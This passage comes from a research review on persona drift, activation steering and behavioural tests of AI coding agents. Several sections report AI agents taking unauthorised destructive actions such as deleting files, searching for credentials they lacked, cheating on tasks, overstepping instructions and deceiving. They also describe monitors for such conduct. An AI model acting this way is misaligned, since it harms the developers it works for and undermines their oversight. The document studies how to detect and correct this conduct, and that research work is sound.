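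All of these scores measure competence. The study's measure closest to character is how often the agent repeated a failed command word for word. This rate hardly changed, from 11.7% without steering to between 11.5% and 15.0% with it.

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where in an agent's work the steering has its effect. They used features from a sparse autoencoder to steer along three scales of emotion, each from −10 to 10: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (subdued to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). Their agent, which answered multi-step questions, had a planner, a decider that judged plans and picked the final answer, and an executor that used the tools.

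The agent succeeded most often at moderate settings. Its success rate rose by 16% at valence −3, 17% at arousal +3 and 28% at dominance +3, in relative terms, compared with neutral steering. Steering affected planning and deciding most. Mildly negative valence increased the share of workable plans by a third, while pleasant or excited settings made the agent revise its plans less often. The executor changed least, which Sun and colleagues attribute to tool use being objective.

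If that also holds for persona directions, a reading or an intervention would matter most where an agent decides what to do, and least on the text of the command. The percentage gains are less certain than they appear, because they are the best of several settings on each scale. Sun and colleagues compared their features with randomly chosen ones, which had much weaker effects, but they ran this control on a logic test and not on the agent.

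### Persona directions in real agent sessions

The most direct evidence comes from sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted to know why the model sometimes took unauthorised destructive actions, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. Its researchers collected examples from internal use, cut each transcript just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to take a destructive action when it reasoned first.

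The researchers then steered the model with a large set of emotion vectors, persona vectors and sparse features, and found three groups with reliable effects. Persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" and vectors for unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, made the model reason more often before acting and take fewer destructive actions. Vectors for pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made it reason less often before acting and take more destructive actions.

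They also took readings without steering in real tool-using sessions, comparing the actions before a destructive step with the actions before a pause for reasoning in otherwise similar transcripts. Before destructive steps, readings were lower on average for the careful personas and unpleasant emotions, and higher for pleasant emotions. Steering along the same persona directions in such sessions changed how often the agent acted recklessly.

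There are several reasons for caution. The three groups are the ones from a large panel that worked, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention a comparison with random directions. Each reported effect is the difference between steering towards a vector and steering away from it, so either one could be producing the effect. The experiment also used an earlier version of the model, in which the problem was more pronounced.

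Peiris's deeper objection is that paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a character trait, had the same effect. That would make sense if each vector pushed the model towards treating its situation as risky. The lower readings before a destructive action would then reflect a situation that looked safe rather than a less careful character. Unpleasant emotions also do not always protect against bad conduct, since desperation preceded the gaming of tasks. Anthropic's interpretation is that pleasant emotions favour acting at once, while unpleasant ones and careful personas favour stopping to think. This would also fit the security agent, which calm helped slightly if at all. That agent had five steps per question and extended reasoning switched off, so it had little opportunity to benefit from deliberating.

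Anthropic's researchers also gave the same transcripts to the finished model and the base model and compared the readings. Emotion readings were mostly similar, but readings for the careful personas were higher in the finished model. So at least one part of what post-training adds to the character is detectable in agent sessions. The comparison cannot show how much of it carries over from chat. For example, if the readings on agent text were 2 for the base model and 5 for the finished model, the finished model's reading in chat might be 5 or 9.

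Post-training had mixed effects in these sessions. When both models continued transcripts cut off just before some form of misconduct, the finished model was somewhat less deceptive and destructive than the base model, but it cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often. Anthropic traced some of this to training examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour, but had little success tying it to general internal mechanisms. An agent can thus misbehave because of its training, without drifting from its trained character, and restoring that character would not fix the problem.

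Two other findings in the system card affect how much to trust a single reading from an agent run. When Anthropic used sparse features to search training transcripts for misconduct, it had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading or writing fiction about the concept. This supports keeping tool outputs separate from the model's own text. And in a session where the model had searched for credentials it did not have, either increasing or decreasing a feature for unsafe code reduced the searching. The model worked by ordinary means when the feature was decreased and often refused to continue when it was increased. A high reading on such a feature could therefore come before either the bad action or a refusal.

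Anthropic compared agent sessions with other agent sessions, and one model with another on the same text. A search of developers' system cards and recent preprints found no study that projects tool-using runs onto the Assistant Axis, and none that measures any persona direction on the same tasks in both chat and an agent harness. The measurement is feasible because Lu and colleagues have published their code and the three models they studied are openly available. Running one of these models on coding tasks with tools, and measuring its position on the axis at the start of each of its turns, would give the first direct measurement.

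## Behavioural tests on long coding sessions

Outsiders can test a commercial coding agent by interrupting a long session with questions and comparing the answers with those the same model gives in other settings. They cannot read the activations of most such agents, because the companies that run them keep the models' weights private. Behavioural tests cannot identify the internal cause of an answer, but they cover many more models and much longer histories than the activation studies, so they can show where reading activations would be most useful.

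*ContextEcho* is the largest such test. Its October 2026 version, which replaces the May version, uses 57 sessions that 29 people donated from their own work with Claude Code and Codex CLI. The session it examines most closely has 9,643 messages, whereas the simulated conversations used for the Assistant Axis results stopped at 15 turns.

### Questioning a copy of the session

The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, give a model the text before the cut, and ask it to pause the coding and answer one unrelated question. They ask the question only in a copy of the session, so the answer cannot affect the rest of the original transcript.

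The 25 questions cover the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user, and view of itself as a programmer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0, for a personal claim without any hedge, to 3, for the kind of hedging people expect of an AI assistant. For example, after reading only filler text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it had no favourite programming language in the way humans do, then described Python's practical merits. About halfway through the coding session, it simply answered "Python" and praised the instant feedback.

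The filler text has the same length and structure as the session. The measure of drift is

gap = score after filler − score after the session

and a positive gap means that the session made the model's answers less like the hedged ideal.

The main comparison tested 23 models from ten organisations on one Claude Code session, nearly all of them at 12 points in the session. It used only the five questions about programming, such as whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Scores fell by at least 0.30 for seventeen models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0.83 and GPT-5-mini by 0.65, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed and Cohere's small Command R7B rose by 0.15. The largest fall, 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, is based on a single point in the session. Three more models fell by 0.25 to 0.28, so the count of seventeen depends a good deal on the cut-off.

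A small gap does not always mean a stable Assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, which *ContextEcho* treats as an unexplained exception. Opus 4.1 already hedged little after the filler text, scoring only 0.88, so its score could not fall much.

All 23 models also read a transcript that Claude had written, so for models from other companies, the test measures how readily they pick up the manner of someone else's text. The results don't show whether they would change in the same way over a long session of their own, which the researchers list as untested.

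The models still called themselves AI. Across six models that drifted, the average gap was only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?", compared with 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user and 0.61 on the programming questions.

### Early onset, and compaction

If a long task gradually weakened the persona, the gap should grow as the session goes on. To find out when the gap appears, the researchers tested four Claude models at closely spaced points near the start of the session.

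| Messages into the session | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

For the three models that changed, each value is uncertain by about ±0.4, but most of the change had happened within 25 messages, and in Sonnet 4.5 it was present after one. The word "drift" doesn't fit this well, because across all 57 sessions the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank very slightly.

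Compaction made little difference. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. This is stronger evidence against a lasting reset than against a brief one. In the session they studied most closely, the reading after each compaction came 100 messages later, and the onset results show that 25 messages of coding can be enough to produce the full effect. The model could have returned to its usual manner just after a compaction and lost it again before the next reading.

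The exact history doesn't matter much either. When the researchers shuffled a real session or substituted an unrelated one, the scores were within 0.02 points of those after the true history. Sonnet 4.5's score also fell by 0.62 in a session of document work with no programming, so the effect isn't specific to code.

Two further controls suggest that much of the change has little to do with agent work. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 points lower after real sessions than in an empty chat, but only 0.20 points lower than after meaningless placeholder text, so the placeholder text alone lowered the score by about 0.48 points. Without the placeholder control, researchers would have attributed the full 0.68-point drop to the sessions.

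These results fit a model that adjusts its manner to the kind of text it is given. They fit less well with the persona selection model, in which evidence about the speaker accumulates message by message, unless a few messages are enough to establish who the speaker is.

The *ContextEcho* results also do not contradict the finding by Lu and colleagues that coding conversations stay near the Assistant end of the axis. That study measured activations on replies about code, while *ContextEcho* asks personal questions, a type that moved models away from the Assistant in the earlier study. A model could stay close to the Assistant while it codes and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

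### How far the judges agree

GPT-5 rescored 190 of the answers from the main comparison. Its score matched Sonnet 4.6's on 61% of them and was within one point on 94%. The average gap on this sample was 0.32 with either judge's scores.

For individual models, the number of answers mattered more than the choice of judge. With five answers in each condition, the judges disagreed about whether Haiku 4.5 had drifted, and both gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00. With 25 times as many answers, both found a large positive gap for Haiku (0.90 and 0.82) and a moderate positive gap for DeepSeek (0.44 and 0.54). The change in DeepSeek's result shows that two judges can agree on a gap that is only sampling noise.

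The judges' scores no longer agree when the effect is small. With Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the average gap for Sonnet 5 over all 57 sessions was 0.165. The averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, and their consensus was 0.037, about 1% of the scale. It is therefore unclear whether Sonnet 5 drifts on this measure.

The ranking of models is more reliable, since every judge put Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2026 the researchers added three newer models, again with Sonnet 4.6 as judge. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the project, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 Astra had a gap of 0.01. Newer models are therefore not always steadier.

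### Effects on output format and on tool calls

Some consequences can be measured without a judge. The researchers asked for a single-line shell command with no introduction and no markdown, and a program checked whether the reply complied. The table shows the results for the four Claude models alongside their persona gaps. The compliance figures pool three sessions, and the lengths are medians from the main session.

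| Model | Persona gap | Fall in format compliance | Length of reply relative to filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 52.9 points | 2.3 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20.3 points | 6.8 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 37.9 points | 7.5 times |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 17.5 points | 7.9 times |

A long session seems to change several of a model's habits at once, and the persona score is a poor predictor of the other changes. Opus 4.1 had no persona gap but became the wordiest of the four models, while Haiku had the largest gap and lengthened its replies least. *ContextEcho* nevertheless describes the broken formats as a harmful effect of persona drift. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, though several also wrote far longer replies.

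The coding session had no effect on Sonnet 4.6's compliance when it had to answer with one word or an exact string of JSON. Long sessions weaken compliance when the instruction leaves some freedom, but newer models often follow strict formats almost perfectly.

Tool calls changed in the other direction. At 25 points in the session, the researchers asked three models for the next tool call and scored how closely its arguments matched the original agent's. Scores were 0.15 to 0.22 higher with the real session as context than with an equally long session on another task. This comparison excludes cases where either reply contained no usable call. Counting those as zero reduces the gains to between 0.07 and 0.14, and only Kimi K2.6's remains statistically significant.

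The gain probably comes from details the model can reuse from the recent text, such as file paths, rather than from persona. In Sonnet 4.6, the gain averaged 0.32 when the next step continued the task in that text and 0.02 when it did not. In a small check on four new tasks, with three attempts each, a drifted history had no consistent effect on how the model worked.

### The inserted exchange and its placebos

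The hedged manner returned when the researchers inserted four messages, about 78 tokens in all, between the session and the question. The first reminds the model that it is an AI assistant and has no aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. The model acknowledges this, is asked for a shell command, and replies with only the command. After this exchange, nearly every model in the main comparison scored close to 3.

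To find out which part of the exchange matters, the researchers replaced its content and kept its shape, using Sonnet 5 on ten sessions.

| Inserted before the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Request for terse note headings | 1.90 |
| Request for bare unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Request for short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder with the command example | 2.91 |
| Written reminder given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

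The placebos contain nothing about persona but still produce between a quarter and just under half of the rise, so part of the effect is a general reset that any brief, disciplined exchange can provide. On four other output formats, the placebo worked about as well as the reminder. Sonnet 5 complied 82% of the time after the session alone, 90% after the reminder and 89% after the unit-conversion placebo.

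Following a recent instruction is enough to explain the remaining rise on the personal questions. The model reads in the reminder that it has no aesthetic preferences, and is then asked what kind of code it finds beautiful. A restored character would also produce a high score.

After the reminder, both models hedged far more than they did without any coding session. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler text and 2.77 after the reminder, and Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.47 to 3.00, so "restored" is also not quite the right word. The reminder seems to make the models talk in one particular assistant style, whatever their own default is.

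The reminder works well in practice. In Sonnet 5 its effect lasted for at least 100 further messages, while the effect of restating the session's original goal faded towards zero. The reminder worked slightly less well in the system prompt than in a recent user message.

### What a favourite language is evidence of

*ContextEcho* says it measures "behavioral register", meaning the manner of the answers, and does not claim that any internal persona changed. It warns against using its scores to call one model safer than another.

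That restraint is justified because the Assistant can name a favourite language without changing persona. In one of its lower-scoring replies, Sonnet 4.5 recommended Python because the project's tools depended on it, as a helpful colleague would. The scoring also depends on the assumption that the trained character hedges. Developers may have trained some models to state opinions openly, and those models would get low scores for behaving as intended.

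A change in the agent's character should affect more than what it says about its preferences. For example, it should also affect how honestly the agent reports on its work. None of the 25 questions covers this, and the tool-call tests measure accuracy rather than honesty or care.

### An assigned persona that is no longer the speaker

The models' manner changed during the coding sessions, but their stated identity mostly stayed the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports the reverse in agents that kept conversing normally after they had stopped being their assigned character. Fraile Navarro calls this latent identity reversion.

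The case began with a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through Discord. At intervals, the harness sent it an automatic message, called a heartbeat, prompting it to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026 the user sent an ordinary greeting, and the agent replied as if Paul were someone else and as if it had no way to reach Discord.

The agent lost its persona, Paul, because the harness supplied Paul's description when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one logged example, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The conversation history was intact, so the model could still read everything it had said as Paul. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had worn the persona away, but the agent never failed in 46 tests that kept the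 persona in the system prompt on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation.

This fault made a useful experiment possible, because the description could be removed while the history stayed.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Description present on every turn, then 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Description only on the first turn, then 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
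| Description only on the first turn, then a conversation rich in references to the persona | 0 of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else |
| Description missing, then restored for the test message | 10 of 10 sessions answered as Paul |

A session failed if the agent treated Paul as another person, did not recognise that its user was speaking to it, or sent the user the code word it uses to acknowledge a heartbeat. All ten sessions failed after one heartbeat, and fifteen heartbeats caused no more failures. Losing the description therefore made the persona vulnerable, and whether it survived depended on the next few messages. The heartbeat was automatic and contained almost nothing about Paul, so it isn't clear which property caused the failures.

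More worryingly, most agents that seemed to recover did not identify as Paul when asked. When the user objected that they were plainly talking on Discord, 13 of the 37 failed agents returned to normal conversation. Fraile Navarro then asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the description throughout. The other recovered agents answered as Claude, and some mentioned Paul as the bot's name.

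He revised the scoring scheme behind those counts after the coders disagreed. Many replies mentioned both names, and the revised score is based on which one the agent uses for itself. Under the original scheme the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the revision hardly affects the conclusion.

In another variant, the greeting did not mention Paul by name. Ten agents without the description showed no sign of trouble that a user would have noticed, but all ten said they were Claude when asked.

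Paul is a character laid over the model's default persona, and the model returns to that default when his description disappears. If the Assistant Axis works as intended, its reading should then rise, so an operator who watched only for low readings would miss the change.

A less dramatic reading is that "I'm Claude" is a reasonable and truthful answer, because the remaining system prompt belongs to Claude Code, the underlying model is Claude, and Paul appears only in old messages. Still, the experiment mainly shows that having a persona in the context does not make the model speak as that persona. It covers one model in one harness, with the heartbeats sent in quick succession rather than over days.

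### Removing an identity file, and watching the text

Paul's description named him and set out his role. *Is this machine playing?* removed a looser kind of identity text, a file that tells agents on a simulated island that they are curious, easily bored and free to swear, and that they should hold strong opinions. The five agents without it still ran for thirty hours under the name Eko. Their system prompt also left out other instructions, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the file.

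Its measure is also coarse, because it counts how many different activities an agent has taken up from a fixed list, such as building towers or drawing patterns with blocks. An agent that had lost its strong opinions and stopped swearing but still built towers would get the same count. So the lack of a clear change in that count, noted earlier, is weak evidence about persona.

The island agents are more informative about how an agent's own notes affect its behaviour. Thirteen of them started with the same identity file and the same world, but their histories diverged widely, partly because of the notes they wrote for themselves. One agent had wrongly noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased this belief from its files. Another never recorded the jump needed to reach raised platforms and never stood on one. An observer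 could think these two agents were timid or careless by character, when each lacked a piece of knowledge. A coding agent that keeps notes between sessions could mislead an observer in the same way.

Developers can also monitor the text of a session continuously, without access to the model's weights and without interrupting the session. The detector uses a separate embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. The developer writes two lists of examples, one of wanted behaviour ("I check the deployed page before I report success") and one of unwanted behaviour ("I skip the tests because the change is small"). The detector compares each new message with both lists and raises an alert when the message is closer to the unwanted list.

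A detector that compares messages with lists of examples measures different things depending on whose messages it is run on. On the user's messages, it detects requests that invite bad conduct, which the agent may well refuse. It can also flag notices that the harness inserts as user messages, because they share technical words with the examples. If a developer adds examples similar to the misclassified messages and then retests on the original set, accuracy will rise whether or not the detector has improved. A fair test needs messages from real sessions that were not used to write the lists, labelled by someone other than the developer. Even a detector that passes this test only recognises a kind of text, so it cannot distinguish a careless character from a careful one quoting a careless instruction.

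### Internal measurements that would tell persona from style

*ContextEcho* is a partial exception to the lack of Assistant Axis readings on tool-using sessions, because it includes one small activation measurement. To set the steering strength for an experiment, the researchers compared Qwen 3 32B's projection on the axis after about 3,000 tokens of the coding session with its projection in an empty chat. Qwen was reading Claude's session and ran no tools itself. The difference between the two readings could also come from the session's length or the presence of code, since an empty chat controls for neither.

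A better version could use the same model, because its answers drifted in all 57 sessions. The researcher would measure the projection at the marker that opens the model's reply, before the model has written anything, after four kinds of context: the real session, a shuffled session, filler text and no earlier text. Measuring it with and without the personal question would show whether the session has already shifted the projection or whether the question does so.

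The next step is to separate hedging from character. The default Assistant can answer a set of questions twice, once with its usual disclaimers and once directly, under instructions that mention only style. Subtracting the average activations gives a style direction. Let *a* be the Assistant Axis and *s* the style direction, both at unit length, and let *d* be the average change in activation from filler to session. The part of the change along the axis that the style direction does not account for is

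d · a − (a · s)(d · s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the session lowers the reading on the axis by 2 and the reading on the style direction by 3, and that the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Style then accounts for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 of the fall on the axis, leaving 0.2 as possible evidence of a different character. The subtraction may remove too much, because hedging is part of the Assistant's character in some models. The test would be worth repeating with directions for honesty and caution, which matter more to an agent's conduct than whether it says it likes Python.

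The inserted exchange offers another test. The reminder and the unit conversions both improve compliance with formats. If only the reminder moves the model along the axis, it has an effect specific to persona. The researchers have not measured whether the reminder changes the model's projection onto the axis.

The Paul experiment may offer the cleanest comparison, because some of the agents that had reverted wrote much as Paul would have, so style is nearly constant while identity differs. Fraile Navarro proposes comparing the internal state of agents in four conditions: those that kept the description, those that reverted without any sign, those that openly treated Paul as someone else, and those that seemed to recover. Researchers would need an open model and would first have to reproduce the reversion in it. They could find a direction for "speaking as Paul" by subtracting the model's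 activations on replies that talk about Paul from its activations on replies in which it is Paul. If activations along this direction are high in the agents with the description and low in the silent reverters before either group writes anything, the wording of their replies cannot explain the difference. The presence of the description would still be a confound, so researchers should also include the sessions in which the description was missing but the model kept speaking as Paul because the conversation referred to him often.

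## Steering a model back towards the Assistant

If an agent has moved away from its trained character, anyone who can edit its activations can try to push them back along the Assistant Axis while it works. Lu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, constant steering and activation capping. Both made chat models less likely to act as harmful characters, but they did not test either method on an agent. Studies that steer along other directions give some idea of how these methods might affect one.

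### Constant steering

Constant steering adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token:

h ← h + αv

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the direction, scaled to unit length, and α is the strength. Lu and colleagues set α relative to the average length of the activations at the chosen layer, because the same α changes a short vector proportionally more than a long one.

The researchers tested steering on 1,100 pairs of a system prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. Each system prompt told the model to be a character who would probably help with the request. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. The judge model's verdicts matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

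Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, while refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. The model mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. In one example, the prompt told Llama to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Llama proposed vandalism and cyber attacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it. A direction that only triggered refusals would not produce such an answer. The model seems to have answered as a more moderate speaker, even though the prompt described an extremist.

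Constant steering also changes tokens that need no correction. At a strength of 2, it moves a token with a projection of 3 to 5, but it moves one already at 6 to 8.

### Activation capping

Activation capping changes an activation only if its projection is below a floor, τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation on the axis. Despite the name, the rule sets a minimum. (Replacing "min" with "max" would set a maximum.)

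With the unit direction (0.8, 0.6) again, an activation of (3, 1) has a projection of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. If the floor is 5, then min(3 − 5, 0) = −2. Subtracting −2 times the direction adds (1.6, 1.2) to the activation, which gives (4.6, 2.2). The new projection is 3.68 + 1.32 = 5, equal to the floor, and the component perpendicular to the direction is unchanged. If the projection had been 6, min(6 − 5, 0) would be 0 and the activation would stay the same.

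To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues looked at the distribution of projections over 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and some from other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving abilities. It is also roughly the default Assistant's average, which is much lower than one might expect in a sample full of other characters, so the percentile alone is a poor guide to how strict the floor is. With the floor at the Assistant's own average, a good deal of ordinary Assistant text must fall below it, and capping will alter that text too.

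Capping worked best when applied to several adjacent layers in the later part of the network, using a separate version of the axis for each layer. Capping a single layer was not enough to be useful. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

With these settings, harmful answers to the persona-based prompts fell by nearly 60%. Lu and colleagues checked whether abilities had declined, using samples from four tests: IFEval (541 problems on following instructions), MMLU Pro (1,400 questions on general knowledge), GSM8k (1,000 mathematics problems) and EQ-Bench (171 problems on emotional intelligence). They report no loss of performance, and some settings slightly raised some scores. Capping also reduced the harm in conversations that had drifted without a persona-based prompt, including the one in which Llama had begun to encourage suicidal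 thoughts.

The 60% reduction is relative. If 65.3% to 88.5% of answers are harmful to begin with, it leaves 26% to 35% harmful, still far above the rate for the bare questions. The 60% figure is also probably a little optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by their results on the same kind of prompts. They compared settings by adding up the changes on the four ability tests, so a gain on one test could offset a loss on another.

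More importantly for agents, none of the four tests was an agent task. A model can solve a mathematics problem under capping and still produce a malformed tool call or fail to recover from an error message. The harmful prompts were also direct instructions to be someone else, but an agent can become careless without such an instruction.

### Why a floor set in chat may not suit an agent

In chat, a projection below the floor usually comes from an unusual character. In an agent run, shell commands and file listings might lower it by themselves. Suppose an agent's projection is 6 on prose and 3 on code, with no change in character. With a floor of 5, capping would leave the prose alone and raise the projection of every code token by 2. The confound that misleads an observer would then also cause an unnecessary change to the model's working state while it writes commands.

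Tool outputs raise a similar problem. In their tests, Lu and colleagues capped every token. Beckmann and Butlin suggested that a model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads the user's message. If it does the same for tool outputs, capping a hostile email could make the model represent the sender as more like a helpful assistant, which would be undesirable in an agent that has to recognise fraud. Capping only the model's own tokens would avoid this.

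Even a push of an appropriate size may affect behaviour differently in chat and in an agent run. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, measured this difference directly, but for a direction that governs refusal, not for the Assistant Axis. The results are therefore relevant to whether a strength chosen in chat also works in an agent, but they don't address whether steering restores a persona.

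Pinto gave each model the same items in a plain chat and in the ReAct format, in which a model alternates between reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The dummy tools always returned the same values. The agent wrapper added only 144 to 158 tokens to the prompt, so the comparison concerns the format of agent work much more than its length.

### Dose-response curves and their midpoints

A dose-response curve shows how much the behaviour changes at each steering strength. It is typically S-shaped, with little effect at low strengths, a steep rise and then a plateau. The midpoint is the strength that produces half of the full effect. A lower midpoint in the agent format than in chat means the model needs less steering there for the same relative effect.

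The first version of Pinto's paper did not use midpoints. It divided the effect in the agent format by the effect in chat at matched strengths, and these ratios ranged from 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B. The later version argues that such a ratio cannot show what has changed, which an invented example makes clear. Let the effect at strength *d* be

effect = 100% × d⁴ / (d⁴ + m⁴)

with a midpoint *m* of 10 in chat and 8 in the agent format.

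| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9% | 13.2% | 2.25 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 1.42 |
| 20 | 94.1% | 97.5% | 1.04 |

The curves are the same in every row, yet a researcher who tested only a strength of 5 would report that the agent format more than doubles the effect, and one who tested only 20 would report almost no difference. A ratio of 1.42 could also arise if the two midpoints were equal but the maximum effect was 60% in chat and 85% in the agent format. The operator would correct for a difference in midpoints by lowering the strength, but a difference in maximum effect would not mean that the agent had become more sensitive to low strengths.

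Real models can also have the same ratio even when one needs more steering in the agent format and the other needs less. Pinto compared results at 80 pairs of settings in which the midpoint had moved in opposite directions, and the ratios were too close to tell apart in nine pairs.

In the "induce" arm of the experiment, where steering makes the behaviour more frequent, Llama-3.1-8B's midpoint, the steering strength that produces half the full effect, was about 21% higher in the agent format (5.85) than in chat (4.84). Qwen2.5-7B's midpoint was lower in the agent format (20.6) than in chat (33.0), so a strength set at the chat midpoint would be 1.6 times the agent midpoint. Gemma-3-12B's midpoint was also lower in the agent format, at 62% of its chat value.

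Steering strengths can't be compared across models, because each model's activations have their own scale. The largest chat midpoint in the study was 479 times the smallest. Only the change within a model is informative, and no single correction would work for all three of these models.

### How firm the dose comparison is

Pinto fitted curves for eight combinations of a model with steering either towards or against the behaviour, and excluded two of them, OLMo-2-7B steered towards the behaviour and Starling-7B steered against it. Both had failed a validity screen that Pinto fixed in advance, and in both, two ways of estimating the shift disagreed on its sign. For OLMo, the fitted curves gave a shift of +20.4, while the strengths at which the observed responses crossed the halfway level gave −3.6. At high strengths OLMo's text had become incoherent and the response had begun to fall again,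 so neither estimate is trustworthy.

Leaving out OLMo made Pinto's case harder to make, because OLMo's fitted shift would have been a second and larger example of an agent needing more steering. Llama is the only remaining model with a clear shift in that direction. But if the fit leaves out the strongest doses, as two of Pinto's preregistrations require, Llama's shift is still positive, though its interval just includes zero. The evidence that agents can need *less* steering than chat models is firmer.

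With a way to predict the shift, operators would not need to measure a full dose-response curve in the agent format. Pinto tested a predictor measured in both chat and the agent format before the model generates anything, and it ranked the first four and then the first five models perfectly. Before running Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a prediction that its midpoint would rise, and that this rise would be the largest of any model's relative to its scale. The midpoint fell instead, and Pinto reports the predictor as refuted. A perfect ranking of five models is weak evidence when the researcher chose the measure with those models in mind. Operators still have to measure the curve in the agent setting.

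Simpler explanations also failed. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent format than in chat in the five combinations tested, so a push of the same size was relatively larger. That should have made every model more sensitive, but Llama became less sensitive. The result also didn't depend on extracting the direction from chat, at least in the one model where Pinto extracted it from the agent format too.

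The shorter activations matter for capping even though they do not explain the dose shift. If an activation shrinks by 10% without changing direction, a projection of 5.5 becomes 4.95 and falls below a floor of 5. Capping could then act more often on an agent than on a chat model with the same character. This would be easy to check by counting how often capping acts on comparable prose in the two settings.

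The first version of the paper reports that, in three models, the vector Pinto added was still present in the agent's later layers at 83% to 116% of its strength in chat, including in models where the behavioural effect differed. Raising an agent's projection to its chat level therefore does not guarantee the behaviour that went with that level in chat.

All of these results come from a largely automated project in which an AI system wrote the preregistrations and built, ran and scored the tests, while Pinto chose the questions, decided what to claim and reviewed the work. Pinto discloses this and publishes the project's errors at length, but independent replication would be valuable.

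### Format or tool output?

If the agent format itself changes the effect of steering, an operator could calibrate the strength once, at the start of a run. But the right strength might vary throughout the task if tool outputs change the effect.

The first version of Pinto's paper attributed the change to the format. It compared four conditions: a plain chat, a two-turn chat without tools, the ReAct format with a placeholder tool call, and the full format with a working tool. In two tests, the effect had already changed before the model read any tool output. This would fit Pan and colleagues' results on the layout of tool definitions.

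The later version no longer treats this as a finding, because an audit showed that the chat prompt contained an instruction bearing on the measured behaviour and the agent prompt did not. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the new format with the effect of losing that instruction. The earlier series of conditions suggests that the instruction matters little, since removing it produced a change not distinguishable from zero, while changing the format produced one that was. But Pinto now uses this result only as a bound on the instruction's effect, because it came from one steering strength in one model and one arm, and relied on the kind of ratio that the later version rejects.

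Pinto planned an experiment that could have settled whether the ReAct format causes the change. Pinto would have edited the format's text while keeping the information about the task fixed, to see whether the midpoint moved. A preliminary check showed that the planned measurement would not work on any of the models, so Pinto never ran the experiment. The claim remains plausible but untested.

### Directions built from agent work

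A direction built from chat may behave differently in an agent, so another approach is to build the direction from agent runs. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *REVEAL*, using runs by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It attempted each task four times, and the researchers kept the tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. They then passed the records of these attempts through a smaller open model, without having it generate anything, and recorded its activations.

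For each step of a record, they took the smaller model's activation just before the response, *B*, and at the response's first and last words, and computed

change = ½ (first + last) − B

The researchers matched steps from successful attempts with similar steps from failed ones, subtracted the failed step's change from the successful step's, and averaged the differences over attempts and tasks. They scaled this average to unit length to get the steering direction. While the smaller model worked on a task, they added this direction at a strength of 0.5 only to the last token before each response.

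They tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, and on 500 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with tools available.

| Model | Command-line tasks, unsteered | Command-line tasks, steered | Expert questions, unsteered | Expert questions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.7% | 39.3% | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.2% | 25.8% | 22.4% | 25.8% |
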